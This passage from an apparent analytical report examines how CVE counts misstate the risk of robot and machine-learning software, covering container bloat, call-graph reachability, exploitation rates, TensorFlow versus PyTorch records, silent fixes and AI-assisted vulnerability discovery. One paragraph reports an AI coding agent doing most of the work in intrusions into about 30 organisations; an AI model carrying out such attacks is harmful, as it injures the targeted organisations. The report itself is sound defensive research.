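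The study also measured which code was executed rather than which code an attacker can reach. A task opens many files that no attacker can influence, so some of the remaining CVEs may be harmless. But a test run uses ordinary data, and if an attacker's unusual data needs a file that the test never opened, the method counts that reachable file as bloat.

### Why size and CVE counts did not match

Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between the size of the bloat and the number of CVEs. Across the 15 containers, the correlation between the percentage of size removed and the percentage of CVEs removed is only about 0.2. For example, the two TensorFlow training containers in the table started from the same download, and deleting 65% of one and 36% of the other left each with 425 CVEs.

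This happened because most of the bytes and most of the CVEs were in different packages. Machine-learning packages made up 53% to 97% of each container's size but had few CVEs, perhaps because fewer people had searched them for vulnerabilities. Most CVEs were in small general-purpose packages, which the researchers could usually delete almost completely.

Trimming the container that served ResNet removed more than 95% of its general-purpose packages by size but less than 60% of its machine-learning packages. The CVE count fell from 887 to eight, one of medium severity and seven low. The container still classified 75% of pictures correctly and still responded in 1.1 seconds.

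More than half of the 887 CVEs (462) came from one deleted package, linux-libc-dev, which takes up 4.9 MB, or about 0.06% of the container. The next package on the list, part of OpenSSL, had 18.

linux-libc-dev contains kernel headers, which are text files that describe the kernel's functions and data structures. A compiler reads them when it builds a program that has to communicate with the kernel. Dimitri John Ledkov, an engineer at Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, answered a customer's question about three "high" vulnerabilities in the package. In the reply, Ledkov (2024), in *linux-libc-dev-5.4.0-170.188 (Ubuntu 20.04)*, explained that the headers are not executable code and contain no vulnerabilities. A container doesn't have a kernel of its own either, because it uses the kernel of the machine it runs on.

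The 462 CVEs describe real flaws, but in kernel code that wasn't in the container. The scanner counted them because Ubuntu builds linux-libc-dev from the Linux source code, so it assigned Linux's flaws to that package. A post on Grype's user forum, *Indirect matches (vulnerabilities affecting the upstream packages) are sometimes too broad*, describes a more extreme case, in which Grype reported 3,639 matches for a small package that also comes from the kernel's source.

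Grype now leaves out kernel flaws matched to header packages unless the user asks for them, according to *Kernel headers ignore*, another post on the forum. That default would probably cut the count for the same ResNet container from 887 to about 425.

Excluding the CVEs in linux-libc-dev, the cleanup removed 417 of 425, or 98%, so it is still true that most of this container's listed flaws were in unused files. But the original count of 887 was a poor measure of its risk, and a comparison of two containers could depend mostly on whether one of them included kernel headers.

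### Unused code inside the libraries

Deleting whole files misses a lot of bloat, because a task may open a library of several hundred megabytes to use a few functions. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) therefore looked for bloat inside the libraries. They tested ten tasks on PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers, a library for running language models.

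The researchers' tool needed different methods for CPU code and GPU code. Before a program can start a function on an Nvidia GPU, it has to request that function from the driver by name. The tool recorded those names, found the sections of each library that contained the functions, and overwrote the unused sections with zeros. It did something similar for CPU code.

The tool removed up to 72% of the ordinary code and up to 75% of the GPU code without changing the tasks' results. One task was training MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition model that a robot might use. This task loaded 113 PyTorch libraries with about 616,000 ordinary functions, 93% of them unnecessary.

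Different tasks needed many of the same functions. In PyTorch's main GPU library, the ordinary functions used to train MobileNetV2 and those used to run it overlapped by 96%. Those used by MobileNetV2 and a large language model overlapped by more than 70%. A few common functions may therefore account for much of the library code that runs on robots doing different jobs.

Over 80% of the deleted GPU sections were for other GPU models. One PyTorch library contained code for six generations of Nvidia chips, but a machine can use only the sections that match its own GPU. The rest, like kernel headers, can't run on that machine whatever an attacker sends, so they don't add to the robot's exposure.

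Zhang and Ali-Eldin didn't check how many CVEs the deletions removed. Because much of the deleted code could never have run, the deletions may have improved security far less than they reduced code size.

### Following the calls

A security team can also check whether a flaw matters by building a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others. If no chain of calls leads from the program to the flawed function, the team can usually give that flaw a low priority.

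Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*, studied ten flaws in libraries such as OpenSSL, FFmpeg and SQLite. They searched the 100,000 most popular packages on PyPI for compiled copies of these libraries. About 2% of the packages contained compiled copies of any outside library, but 28% of PyPI packages depended on a package that did.

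For the ten flaws together:

- 538 copies had a version number on the list of vulnerable versions.
- 273 of those copies actually had the flaw.
- In 39 cases, the package's Python code could reach it.

The drop from 538 to 273 came from excluding copies that a Linux distributor had already fixed. Distributors often add a security fix to an old version of a library without upgrading it, so a scanner that relies on the project's version number raises a false alarm. The second drop came from the call graphs.

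For each flaw, the researchers then chose a popular package with that flaw and found other packages that required a vulnerable version of it.

| Package with the flaw | Flawed library inside it | Packages requiring a vulnerable version | Packages that can reach the flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | FreeType, which draws text | 3,424 | 104 | 3% |
| PyAV | FFmpeg | 107 | 57 | 53% |
| igraph | libxml2, which reads XML | 70 | 2 | 3% |
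| pycurl | curl | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| pymssql | OpenSSL | 34 | 29 | 85% |
| Three others | Various | 140 | 76 | 54% |
| Total | | 3,831 | 312 | 8% |

Alexopoulos and colleagues described the result as a 92% reduction in noise. But Pillow accounts for 89% of the packages in the table. Without it, 208 of the remaining 407 packages (51%) could reach the flaw.

Much of the difference probably comes from what each library does. Many programs use Pillow to open or resize pictures and never draw text with it. PyAV's FFmpeg flaw is in the function that outputs each decoded video frame, and almost any program that reads video has to call that function. A robot maker who uses Pillow to resize camera frames could probably ignore the FreeType flaw, but one who uses PyAV to read a video stream should assume the FFmpeg flaw is reachable.

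In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) ran the scanners Grype and Trivy on 16 open-source projects and read the code to check all 113 alerts. They confirmed nine, or 8%. The four Python projects produced 28 of the alerts, and the four they confirmed were all in beets, a program for organising music. An automatic check of function calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms.

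The test for a real alert was fairly lenient. For many alerts, the project only had to use the flawed function, even if no attacker could control the data passed to it. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit fewer than nine flaws. With only four projects in each language, one unusual project can also change the result a lot.

For *VEX-Bench*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) had five people with security experience judge 75 cases from popular Python, Java and Go projects. Each case paired a project with a known flaw in one of its dependencies.

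| Judgement | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw affects the project | 22 | 29.3% |
| The project can't reach the flawed code | 38 | 50.7% |
| The configuration or environment prevents an attack, or the flawed code is missing | 15 | 20.0% |

The 15 cases in the last row show that a call graph alone isn't enough to tell whether an attacker can exploit a flaw. Some of those projects could call the flawed function, but their settings blocked the attack, as in MongoDB's use of Brotli.

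The share of real problems was higher in this study than in Zhou and colleagues', possibly because its cases came from code changes in which a developer had named a CVE and updated the dependency. Developers may be more likely to do this when a flaw worries them.

Judging each case took about half an hour. At that rate, a robot maker with 500 alerts would need about 250 hours to check them all, which is why companies want tools to do it. When all five reviewers judged the same 15 cases separately, their agreement score was 0.667, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They then discussed their differences and settled on common rules.

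### Calls that the tools miss

If a tool wrongly labels a flaw unreachable, the mistake can do more harm than a false alarm because people stop looking at the flaw. Python makes this mistake likely because a program can store functions in a list, pass them around as values and choose which one to call while it runs. Neural-network code often keeps layers in a list and calls each one in turn, so the function's name doesn't appear where the call happens.

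Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tested how often call graphs miss functions that actually run. They used the analyser Joern to draw call graphs of two small Python programs, then ran the programs and recorded which functions executed. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the call graph reached only 11 of 134 functions. Of the 123 that appeared unreachable, the project's own test script ran 86, and the researchers' additional tests raised the total to 113.

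In the other program, Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. The researchers' security scanner had also flagged possible flaws in five asciinema functions that the graph didn't reach, and all five ran.

A few missing links in the graph caused much of the error. asciinema picks the code for commands such as "record" and "play" by storing a reference to it and calling that reference later. Joern missed this step and therefore everything that came after it. Adding four links made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

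The researchers chose programs for which Joern's graph disagreed with a hand-drawn one, so these figures aren't typical error rates for Python. Another way of reading Joern's output might also have found more links. But even the hand-drawn graph of asciinema missed 57 of the functions that ran.

Similar gaps could affect the count of 312 packages that can reach a flaw, because Alexopoulos and colleagues built some of their call graphs with a tool called PyCG. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski cite a comparison on 39 Python projects in which PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the calls that took place. Many of the missing calls were to Python's built-in types, such as lists, and wouldn't lead to a flaw in FreeType, but the count could still be too low. It could also wrongly include some packages, because call graphs contain some paths that a program never takes.

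A robot maker is safer using both tests and call graphs. If a flawed function runs during a test, it is in use, even if the call graph shows no path to it. If it doesn't run and the graph shows no path to it, the maker has a better reason to delay the fix, but still no proof that the function is unreachable.

### When unused code becomes useful to an attacker

A change in settings can make a flaw reachable without any new code. If an administrator adds Brotli to MongoDB's list of compression methods, network messages may reach the flawed library. The warehouse robot's BMP flaw would become reachable if its maker installed a camera that sends BMP pictures. A list of unreachable flaws can therefore become out of date when someone changes how the robot receives data.

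Unused code can also help an attacker who has already exploited another flaw. The attacker can make the program jump between gadgets, which are short sequences of machine instructions already in its memory, so that together they do something harmful. Gadgets can come from functions the robot never calls, because the code only has to be loaded. Zhang and colleagues mention fewer gadgets as one benefit of removing bloat, though they didn't count them. A robot that keeps a few large libraries may still have enough gadgets for an attack.

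An attacker who can run commands on the robot can start any program installed there. The packages that Zhang and colleagues deleted from the ResNet container included software build tools and parts of the Perl programming language, and an attacker might find either useful. But attackers can often download their own tools, in which case deleting these packages only slows them down.

Unused code is more dangerous if it runs with more privileges than the attacker has, as a kernel driver does. Linux can load some drivers when a program asks for them, so an attacker who has taken over the robot's script might exploit a flaw in a driver that the robot never uses. The same attacker would gain little from exploiting an unused image decoder that runs with the script's own privileges.

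Unused code matters more when an attacker already has more access to the robot. Most of its code is irrelevant if the attacker controls only what the camera sees, but if they can run programs on the robot, all the code with higher privileges matters, including code the robot has never used.

### The share of flaws that attackers use

Attackers are known to have used only a small share of listed flaws. VulnCheck (2026) reported that attackers had exploited about 1% of the CVEs from 2025 by the end of that year. People had published code meant to exploit more than 10,000 of them, roughly a fifth, but some of this code was AI-generated, and much of that didn't work.

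About 1% of the 48,150 CVEs from 2025, or roughly 480, have been exploited, and that share will rise as attackers exploit more of them. VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities that year, so perhaps 400 of those were older flaws.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited CVEs in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, compared with 1.9% in the first half of 2025. This percentage is a ratio of two separate counts, and many of the 495 flaws may date from earlier years. It can also fall when people publish more CVEs, even if the number of newly exploited ones stays the same.

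CISA's catalogue has stricter inclusion rules and gives a lower figure. It had 1,726 entries according to GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, or less than 0.6% of the more than 300,000 CVEs on the public list.

The security company Expel reported exploit evidence for 4.2% of more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products. Its definition of exploit evidence is broader and includes demonstration code and predictions of future attacks. For nine of the ten products it describes in detail, Expel counts exactly three flaws with such evidence, the same number it discusses for each product. The 4.2% may therefore partly reflect how many flaws Expel chose to write about.

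None of these percentages measures how many flaws an attacker could use against a particular robot. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that a third of the newly exploited flaws were in content management systems, which people use to run websites. A flaw in a lidar driver could be easy to reach and still never appear on a list of exploited flaws, because few criminals have a reason to attack a lidar sensor.

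When attackers exploit a flaw, they seem to be doing so sooner. VulnCheck found that the median time between a CVE's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Robot makers therefore have less time to test and release a fix.

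## How much do the lists depend on who is searching?

A scan of two machine-learning frameworks listed 218 CVEs for a TensorFlow release and one for a PyTorch release, although PyTorch is only about a third smaller. A fuzzer that researchers ran on both frameworks found dangerous memory errors at similar rates, so most of the gap seems to come from who searched each framework and how each project recorded the results.

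### TensorFlow and PyTorch

The two counts come from a study of bloated containers by Zhang and colleagues, who asked whether machine-learning packages were more secure than ordinary ones or had only received less scrutiny. The same question applies to the two frameworks. If CVE counts were proportional to code size, PyTorch would have about 147 CVEs to TensorFlow's 218, based on Lai and colleagues' line counts.

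Age explains part of the difference. The scan covered TensorFlow 2.6.0, released in August 2021, and PyTorch 1.12.1, released a year later. TensorFlow's own list has about 220 security advisories that affect version 2.6.0. Almost all of them were published after its release, so a scan on release day would have found almost none. But TensorFlow 2.10, which came out about a month after PyTorch 1.12.1, still has 47 advisories published after its release.

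The yearly totals on stack.watch also make it hard to believe that the counts measure the quality of the code:

| Year | TensorFlow CVEs | PyTorch CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 35 | None listed |
| 2021 | 201 | None listed |
| 2022 | 164 | 1 |
| 2023 | 22 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 2 | 16 |

Over three years, TensorFlow went from 201 CVEs to one, and PyTorch has had more since 2024. Neither project rewrote enough of its code to explain this.

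### Who searched TensorFlow

Two groups reported most of the TensorFlow flaws published in 2021. Of that year's 200 advisories, 176 (88%) credit security teams at Qihoo 360 or Baidu, two Chinese technology companies. The teams are credited in 92 and 86 advisories, including two that they share. The other 24 came from everyone else, including TensorFlow's own developers. If both teams had studied PyTorch instead that year, the two frameworks' records might look very different.

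In 2022, at least 42 of the 170 advisories credited researchers at Brown University, who had built a fuzzer. *IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes the fuzzer and reports tests of it on both frameworks. These tests are the best available comparison, because they used the same tool on both, and the versions tested, TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11, were close to those in the container scan.

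IvySyn calls an operator's C++ code directly with unusual inputs, such as a tensor with random dimensions or extreme values. When the operator crashes, IvySyn writes a short Python program that causes the same crash, to show that the flaw can be reached through the functions model developers use. One program called a TensorFlow function that compares two pieces of text, using negative positions in the billions as input. TensorFlow used these positions without checking them and wrote to memory it should not have touched.

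| Result | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Operators tested | 412 | 747 |
| Operators that crashed | 103 | 81 |
| Crashes reproduced from Python | 86 | 49 |
| Reproduced crashes with the more dangerous memory errors | 8 | 19 |
| CVE numbers | 39 | Apparently 0 |

The more dangerous errors are those that might let an attacker read or change the program's memory. The count leaves out null-pointer errors, which normally just stop the program, and four PyTorch GPU crashes that the researchers couldn't analyse.

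TensorFlow's operators had a crash rate of 25%, compared with 11% for PyTorch's. But the dangerous errors affected 1.9% of TensorFlow's operators and 2.5% of PyTorch's, so on this evidence TensorFlow's code was no more likely to let an attacker corrupt memory.

Christou and colleagues don't say how many of the 39 CVE numbers went to each framework. stack.watch lists no PyTorch CVEs from 2023 and only one from 2022, which involved running text as Python code, so all 39 were probably for TensorFlow.

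### What each project counts

Unlike PyTorch, TensorFlow is designed to stop the program when certain internal checks fail. Of the crashes that IvySyn reproduced, 56 in TensorFlow and none in PyTorch were stops of this kind. These stops account for 22 of the 39 CVEs. About a third of TensorFlow's advisories for 2022 mention a failed check in their titles.

This is a real difference between the frameworks, because an attacker who can make a server stop can deny service to its users. But stopping is usually safer than continuing with corrupted memory, so a project can be assigned CVEs for a practice that prevents worse flaws.

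TensorFlow's developers also split similar mistakes into many advisories. In 2021 they published 15 advisories for divisions by zero in different parts of TensorFlow Lite, but later that year a single advisory covered division by zero in "most convolution operators". Under the CVE rules that *Vulnerability Abundance* describes, flaws can have separate numbers if developers can fix each one independently, and a mistake that appears in two products gets a number for each. Two careful people could apply those rules to the same code and reach quite different totals.

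The definition of a vulnerability matters even more. TensorFlow's current security policy treats a model as a program, so running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The developers accept a memory error in an operator as a security flaw only if an attacker can exploit it through an ordinary, production-quality model. Whoever reports the error must demonstrate the attack on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

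Many of the older advisories would probably fail that test, because they describe crashes in operators that someone called directly with strange inputs. A stricter policy could account for much of the fall after 2022. Researchers may also have lost interest in TensorFlow as more people moved to PyTorch, and the yearly totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

The policy also covers input files. TensorFlow's developers consider it safe to open untrusted files in eight formats, including PNG, BMP and GIF. JPEG isn't one of them, so they wouldn't count a flaw as a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it only through a JPEG file. If the warehouse robot used TensorFlow to decode its camera's JPEG frames, such a flaw could seriously affect the robot but never appear on TensorFlow's list.

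PyTorch's policy, as of version 2.6.0, is similar. Its developers regard models as programs. They don't count attacks on the features that let several machines share work as vulnerabilities, because those features accept connections from anyone and are meant only for private networks. The two current policies are too alike to explain a gap of 218 to one, although the projects may have applied different standards in 2021 and 2022.

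Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can depend on a sentence in the documentation. PyTorch's policy said that loading a model in "weights only" mode was secure, as far as the developers knew. In April 2025, a researcher showed that a malicious file could still run code in this mode in version 2.5.1 and earlier, and the report in OSV (2025) cites that assurance. The same attack through the unrestricted mode, which PyTorch's developers warn against, wouldn't have counted as a vulnerability.

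### Numbers from outside the project

A project's policy doesn't fully control its CVE list, because other people can request CVE numbers. Of PyTorch's 16 CVEs from 2025, stack.watch dates 12 to a single day, 25 September, though PyTorch's code hadn't become less secure that day. Several describe wrong or inconsistent results, and one, scored 7.5, describes a "syntax error" in a Python file. They resemble the compiler bugs that fuzzers such as FUEL find.

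People outside a project can also be stricter than the project about what counts as a vulnerability. A feature of Keras 2 could run code from a model file. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described this feature as a code injection vulnerability, while noting TensorFlow's warning that models are programs.

By October 2026, an aggregator's page *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* listed 432 CVEs for TensorFlow, and the same aggregator's *Linux Foundation pytorch Vulnerabilities* listed 31 for PyTorch. Neither framework had an entry in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. The totals would be of little help to a robot maker choosing between the two.

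### Flaws that never get a number

Developers often fix a flaw without asking for a CVE number, which is known as a silent fix. Suppose an image library's developers notice that a function fails to check a picture's height. They add the check, describe the change as "fix crash on bad input" and publish a new version. A robot maker who still uses the old version gets no warning from a scanner.

An attacker can read the same change and work out what was wrong with the old version, so a silent fix mainly hides the flaw from people who rely on lists.

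IvySyn's results give a rough idea of how often flaws are fixed without getting a CVE number. The developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch fixed 61 of the flaws it found, but those flaws received only 39 CVE numbers. If each number covers one flaw, 22 of the 61 fixed flaws (36%) had none.

Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, searched for such fixes on a larger scale. They used security-related keywords to pick out 5,609 code changes from the full history of seven libraries up to September 2021, then read the changes and identified 683 vulnerabilities.

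| Library | Vulnerabilities identified | CVEs in their data |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 250 | 36 |
| NumPy | 149 | None |
| pandas | 84 | None |
| PyTorch | 75 | None |
| Mlpack | 46 | None |
| SciPy | 42 | None |
| scikit-learn | 37 | None |

If the figures are right, only 5% of the vulnerabilities had a CVE number, and six of the seven libraries had no CVEs at all. A robot maker who relied on CVEs would have concluded that only TensorFlow had vulnerabilities.

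Both columns need caution. The researchers looked for CVE numbers in the code changes, where developers often leave them out. NumPy had at least one CVE by then, for the endless loop that Xiao and colleagues found in 2017. TensorFlow had already published about 200 advisories, far more than 36, so the true share with a CVE number must have been higher than 5%.

Harzevili and colleagues also defined vulnerabilities broadly. About a fifth of the 683 were memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, and 64 of these were in NumPy. A leak could eventually stop a robot that runs for weeks, but an attacker can use it only by making the leaking code run many times. Other entries concerned numbers without enough precision, or dates outside the range that pandas can store. Their figures are therefore better evidence that CVE lists leave out many fixes than of how many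 exploitable flaws each library had.

### A change of rule in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel shows how much a project's CVE count can change without any change in its code. Until February 2024, other organisations, such as Linux distributors, assigned most CVE numbers for the kernel, and many fixes never received one. The kernel's developers then gained the right to assign the numbers themselves.

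They decided to give a number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. They reasoned that nearly any kernel bug could be exploitable on some machine, and they couldn't know how each user's machine was set up. They normally assign a number only after a fix is available.

The Linux kernel had a few hundred CVEs in 2023 and more than 3,000 in 2024. Its code grew far less, so its vulnerability density, calculated from each year's CVEs, rose roughly tenfold. A comparison of Linux with another operating system across those two years would mostly reflect the new rule for assigning CVEs.

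The rule publicizes many fixes that a robot maker would otherwise miss. But it leaves the maker with thousands of entries to sort through, many of them for drivers that the robot doesn't have. The kernel's developers recommend installing all their fixes instead of picking individual ones, which is hard to do on a machine that needs new safety tests after every update.

TensorFlow's totals fell over the same period. By 2024, TensorFlow, which the robot might use, had almost no new CVEs, while the robot's kernel had about 60 a week. Adding the two lists would give a total that depends mainly on each project's rules for issuing CVEs.

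### Searching with AI in 2026

Fuzzers and security teams at large companies found most of the flaws described so far. In 2026, language models became a major source of new reports, and the number of CVEs published by mid-November was about twice the total for all of 2025.

In April, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, whose developers are known for checking their code carefully. The flaw could let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD's code about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000. These runs also produced several dozen other findings, which works out to a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

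Other companies have similar systems. In 2025, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, found a flaw in SQLite that Google believed attackers were preparing to use. OpenAI's models helped find the PHP flaws of October 2026. SQLite is built into TensorFlow, so searches like these can lengthen the list of known vulnerabilities for a robot that uses TensorFlow, even when nobody is examining robot software.

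In *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026), Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, reports that its Athena programme had collected more than 40,000 findings from over 500 projects since June and produced more than 2,000 patches. It rated 42% of the findings critical or high. In one six-hour run with a Mythos model, it confirmed more than a dozen flaws in a single project, most of which could let an attacker run code without logging in.

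Chainguard benefits if customers worry about open-source flaws, and a finding isn't necessarily a confirmed vulnerability. Even so, the figures suggest a backlog that CVE totals don't yet include. Chainguard found that writing fixes was easier than telling everyone responsible. It planned to start disclosing the flaws on 28 September, beginning with about 50 of the less serious ones.

All 50 were silent fixes, meaning that developers had already fixed the flaws in their newest versions, in some cases years earlier, but nobody had requested CVE numbers. Chainguard found many such cases because it used the models to examine the software that people actually run, which is often old. It planned to publish patches for the old versions, along with advisories that scanners can read. If other companies do the same, the lists will grow quickly for releases whose code hasn't changed in years.

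Every report creates work for maintainers (the people who look after a project), whether or not it is correct. Python's security team had to deal with the surge described earlier. Curl's developers stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January, partly because people had written so many poor ones with AI. They still confirmed more flaws in 2026 than in any earlier year, so maintainers can face more worthless reports and more important ones at the same time.

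Attackers use AI too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The attackers succeeded in a few cases, and the AI did most of the work. The report described network break-ins, not searches for new flaws in libraries, but the skills overlap, and attackers don't have to report the flaws they find.

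### Do flaws run out?

Fixing a flaw leaves fewer for attackers if a program has a limited number of them, but makes hardly any difference if the supply is practically endless. The security researcher Dan Geer described vulnerabilities in these two cases as "sparse" and "dense".

Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD supports the first view, because reports of flaws in the original code became less frequent. That code made up 61% of the lines in the final release and contained 62% of the flaws reported during the study, so on this measure old and new lines were about equally risky.

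Rescorla was more pessimistic. According to *Vulnerability Abundance*, he found that people discovered flaws at a roughly constant rate, with no clear sign that the supply was shrinking. He argued that finding and fixing flaws might therefore do little for security, especially since publishing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw.

Neither study can directly measure how many flaws remain. Reports could fall because fewer flaws are left or because people have stopped looking, as may have happened with TensorFlow. Reports could also stay constant while the number of remaining flaws shrinks, if more people search each year. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was probably in the code that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went undiscovered for about two decades after their data ended. The flaws that people could find with the methods of the time may have been running out while others remained.

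IvySyn's results make it possible to estimate how many flaws two searchers have missed. The researchers compared it with another fuzzer, DocTer, on 125 TensorFlow operators. Over ten runs, IvySyn found 19 crashes and DocTer found 16, with nine in common. DocTer therefore found nine of IvySyn's 19, or 47%. If it also found 47% of all the crashes there were to find, then:

- estimated total = 19 × 16 / 9 = 34

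The two tools found 26 different crashes between them, which leaves about eight undiscovered. For the PyTorch operators they both tested, the same calculation gives a total of about 25, of which they found 18.

Ecologists use this method to count fish, and it assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some flaws are easier to find than others. Crashes that one fuzzer finds easily are often easy for others to find, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Each search method can also find all the flaws it is good at finding and still miss many others. Language models used to read PyTorch's code, for example, found almost entirely different bugs from the fuzzers.

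### A proof that flaws are infinite

*Vulnerability Abundance* claims to settle the question with a mathematical proof. It presents a 622-line C program called the Vulnerability Factory, which starts with 11 deliberate flaws. Each time someone runs it, the program writes a new source file with five more flaws, turns the file into a separate library and adds one to a counter. After k runs:

- number of flaws = 11 + 5k

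A thousand runs give 5,011 flaws. If the program can run forever, the set of flaws is "countably infinite", which means its members could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

The result depends on what counts as a separate vulnerability. The proof defines a vulnerability by its component, its type of weakness and the details an attacker needs to exploit it. Two flaws are distinct if either the component or the details differ. For example, library number 7 has a buffer of 23 bytes and library number 42 has one of 58. Their flaws count as two vulnerabilities because they are in different components and an attack on one would need changes to work on the other.

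One objection is that all these overflows have the same cause, a line in the generator that copies text without checking its length. Counting by cause would give 16 flaws, the original 11 plus one for each of the five templates, however many times the program ran. *Vulnerability Abundance* replies that CVE rules count by component, and that two libraries with the same kind of bug normally get two CVE numbers. Another objection is that the flaws are deliberate, but the paper points out that the CVE list does not distinguish deliberate flaws from accidental ones.

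The proof is sound under its own definition, but the Vulnerability Factory has endless flaws because it writes endless code, at a steady five flaws per file. A particular release of OpenSSL has a fixed number of lines, so there is a limit to how many places a developer could correct. The proof doesn't show whether that release has ten flaws left or ten thousand, or how quickly people could find them, which is what matters to a robot maker.

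It does illustrate the danger that Mozilla's developers warned about, that new flaws could appear as fast as people fix the old ones.

### New flaws against old ones

A simple model combines the two processes. Suppose developers add the same number of flaws to a program every year, and searchers find and fix the same share of the hidden ones every year. The number of hidden flaws then settles at the point where the two are equal:

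- hidden flaws = flaws added per year / share found per year

Curl's recent releases have introduced about a dozen known flaws a year. Half of its flaws are reported within about six years, which corresponds to finding 11% of the hidden flaws each year. At these rough rates, the model predicts about 110 hidden flaws and 12 reports a year. Curl's developers published nine CVEs in 2025.

Now suppose AI raises the share found to 50% a year. The model predicts 55 reports in the first year, 34 in the second and 23 in the third. Reports eventually fall back to 12 a year, and the number of hidden flaws drops from 110 to 24. Curl had 69 CVEs in 2026 by about November, so at least the first year looks similar.

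In this model, the list grows fastest while the program is becoming safer. If a robot maker saw curl's CVEs increase almost eightfold and switched to a library with fewer CVEs, it might be moving to one that nobody had searched for vulnerabilities.

The model will fail if the rate of new flaws rises, or if better tools reveal types of flaw that earlier searchers couldn't find. Either way, reports would stay high over the next two or three years instead of falling. Curl's totals for 2027 and 2028 should give some evidence about whether its supply of flaws is limited.

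### When faster searching helps the defenders

Rescorla pointed out that publishing a flaw tells attackers where to look. Whether publishing does more good than harm depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw by themselves. Suppose a flaw would otherwise go unpublished for six years, with a 2% chance each year that an attacker finds it. The chance that an attacker finds it within the six years is about 11%. If AI raises the yearly chance to 20%, the six-year chance rises to 74%, which makes keeping the flaw secret much riskier.

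If developers publish a flaw along with its fix, attackers can exploit it only until users install the fix. A browser that updates itself within days gives attackers little time, so searching for flaws faster should help its users.

A small robotics library without a well-funded defender is in a much weaker position, because an attacker with a few thousand dollars could search it for vulnerabilities more thoroughly than its own developers ever have. Companies can help by paying for searches and sending a working patch with each report, as long as someone is there to review it.

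Machines that stay in use after their updates stop are most at risk. Suppose a robot's manufacturer went out of business two years ago, and the robot still runs an old version of a library whose newest version is safe. Faster searching can improve the library every month, but the robot won't receive the fixes. Each published flaw tells attackers about a weakness the robot will always have, and each unannounced fix can reveal one to an attacker who reads the code.

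## What lowers the exposure?

A robot maker can lower exposure by installing less code, choosing code with fewer flaws, letting attackers reach less of it, giving it fewer privileges, or fixing known flaws sooner. Some of the best evidence is for reducing privileges. In a 2017 test, attackers who already controlled a helicopter's camera software couldn't affect its flight. Tools that delete unused code, by contrast, often break the program.

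| What the maker reduces | Main measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Leaving out features, deleting unused code | Broken programs |
| Vulnerability density | Memory-safe languages, well-tested libraries | New bugs from rewriting |
| Reachable code | Checking input, turning off network services | Lost functions |
| Privilege | Separate processes, virtual machines, microkernels | Redesigning the software |
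| Time unpatched | Prompt updates, component inventories | Repeated safety tests |

The robot in the worked example had 5,000 KLOC installed, of which 100 KLOC were reachable. It had one expected reachable flaw and a 63% chance of at least one. Deleting 4,000 KLOC of unreachable code would not change the expected number of reachable flaws or the chance of having one. Halving the reachable code would lower the expected number to 0.5 and the chance to 39%.

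### Leaving code out

The safest way to remove code is usually to leave it out of the build, using options that the library's developers provide. *MERGESHUFFLE* (Zhang and Ali-Eldin, 2026) points out that Heartbleed was in an optional feature of OpenSSL that most users didn't need. OpenSSL's developers told users who couldn't upgrade immediately to rebuild the library without that feature. Similarly, the warehouse robot's maker could build OpenCV without FFmpeg.

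Trimmed software tends to grow again. LibreSSL's developers deleted code early on, but by 2020 the library was about as large as OpenSSL had been when they copied it, according to Blessing and colleagues.

If a library has no suitable build option, a debloating tool can delete its unused code. Some tools rely on tests that cover everything the user wants the program to do. Chisel and Blade, for example, delete a piece of source code, rerun the tests and keep the deletion if the tests pass. Others record which lines run during the tests and delete the rest. Tools based on static analysis don't need tests. The user sets the program's options, such as "decompress only", and the tool works out which functions the program could still call.

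Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, measured how often these tools keep or remove the wrong code. They first trimmed 11 C programs, mostly small Linux commands, by hand. The largest was the web server nginx, which they cut from 80,357 lines to 34,956 by keeping only what it needs to serve fixed web pages. Two researchers trimmed each program separately, and their versions agreed closely. The table compares seven tools with the hand-trimmed programs.

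| Tool | Method | Needed code removed | Unused code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Tests | 71% | 9% |
| Chisel | Tests | 73% | 10% |
| Cov | Tests | 55% | 24% |
| CovA | Tests and static analysis | 29% | 57% |
| LMCAS | Static analysis | 5% | 85% |
| Trimmer | Static analysis | 6% | 66% |
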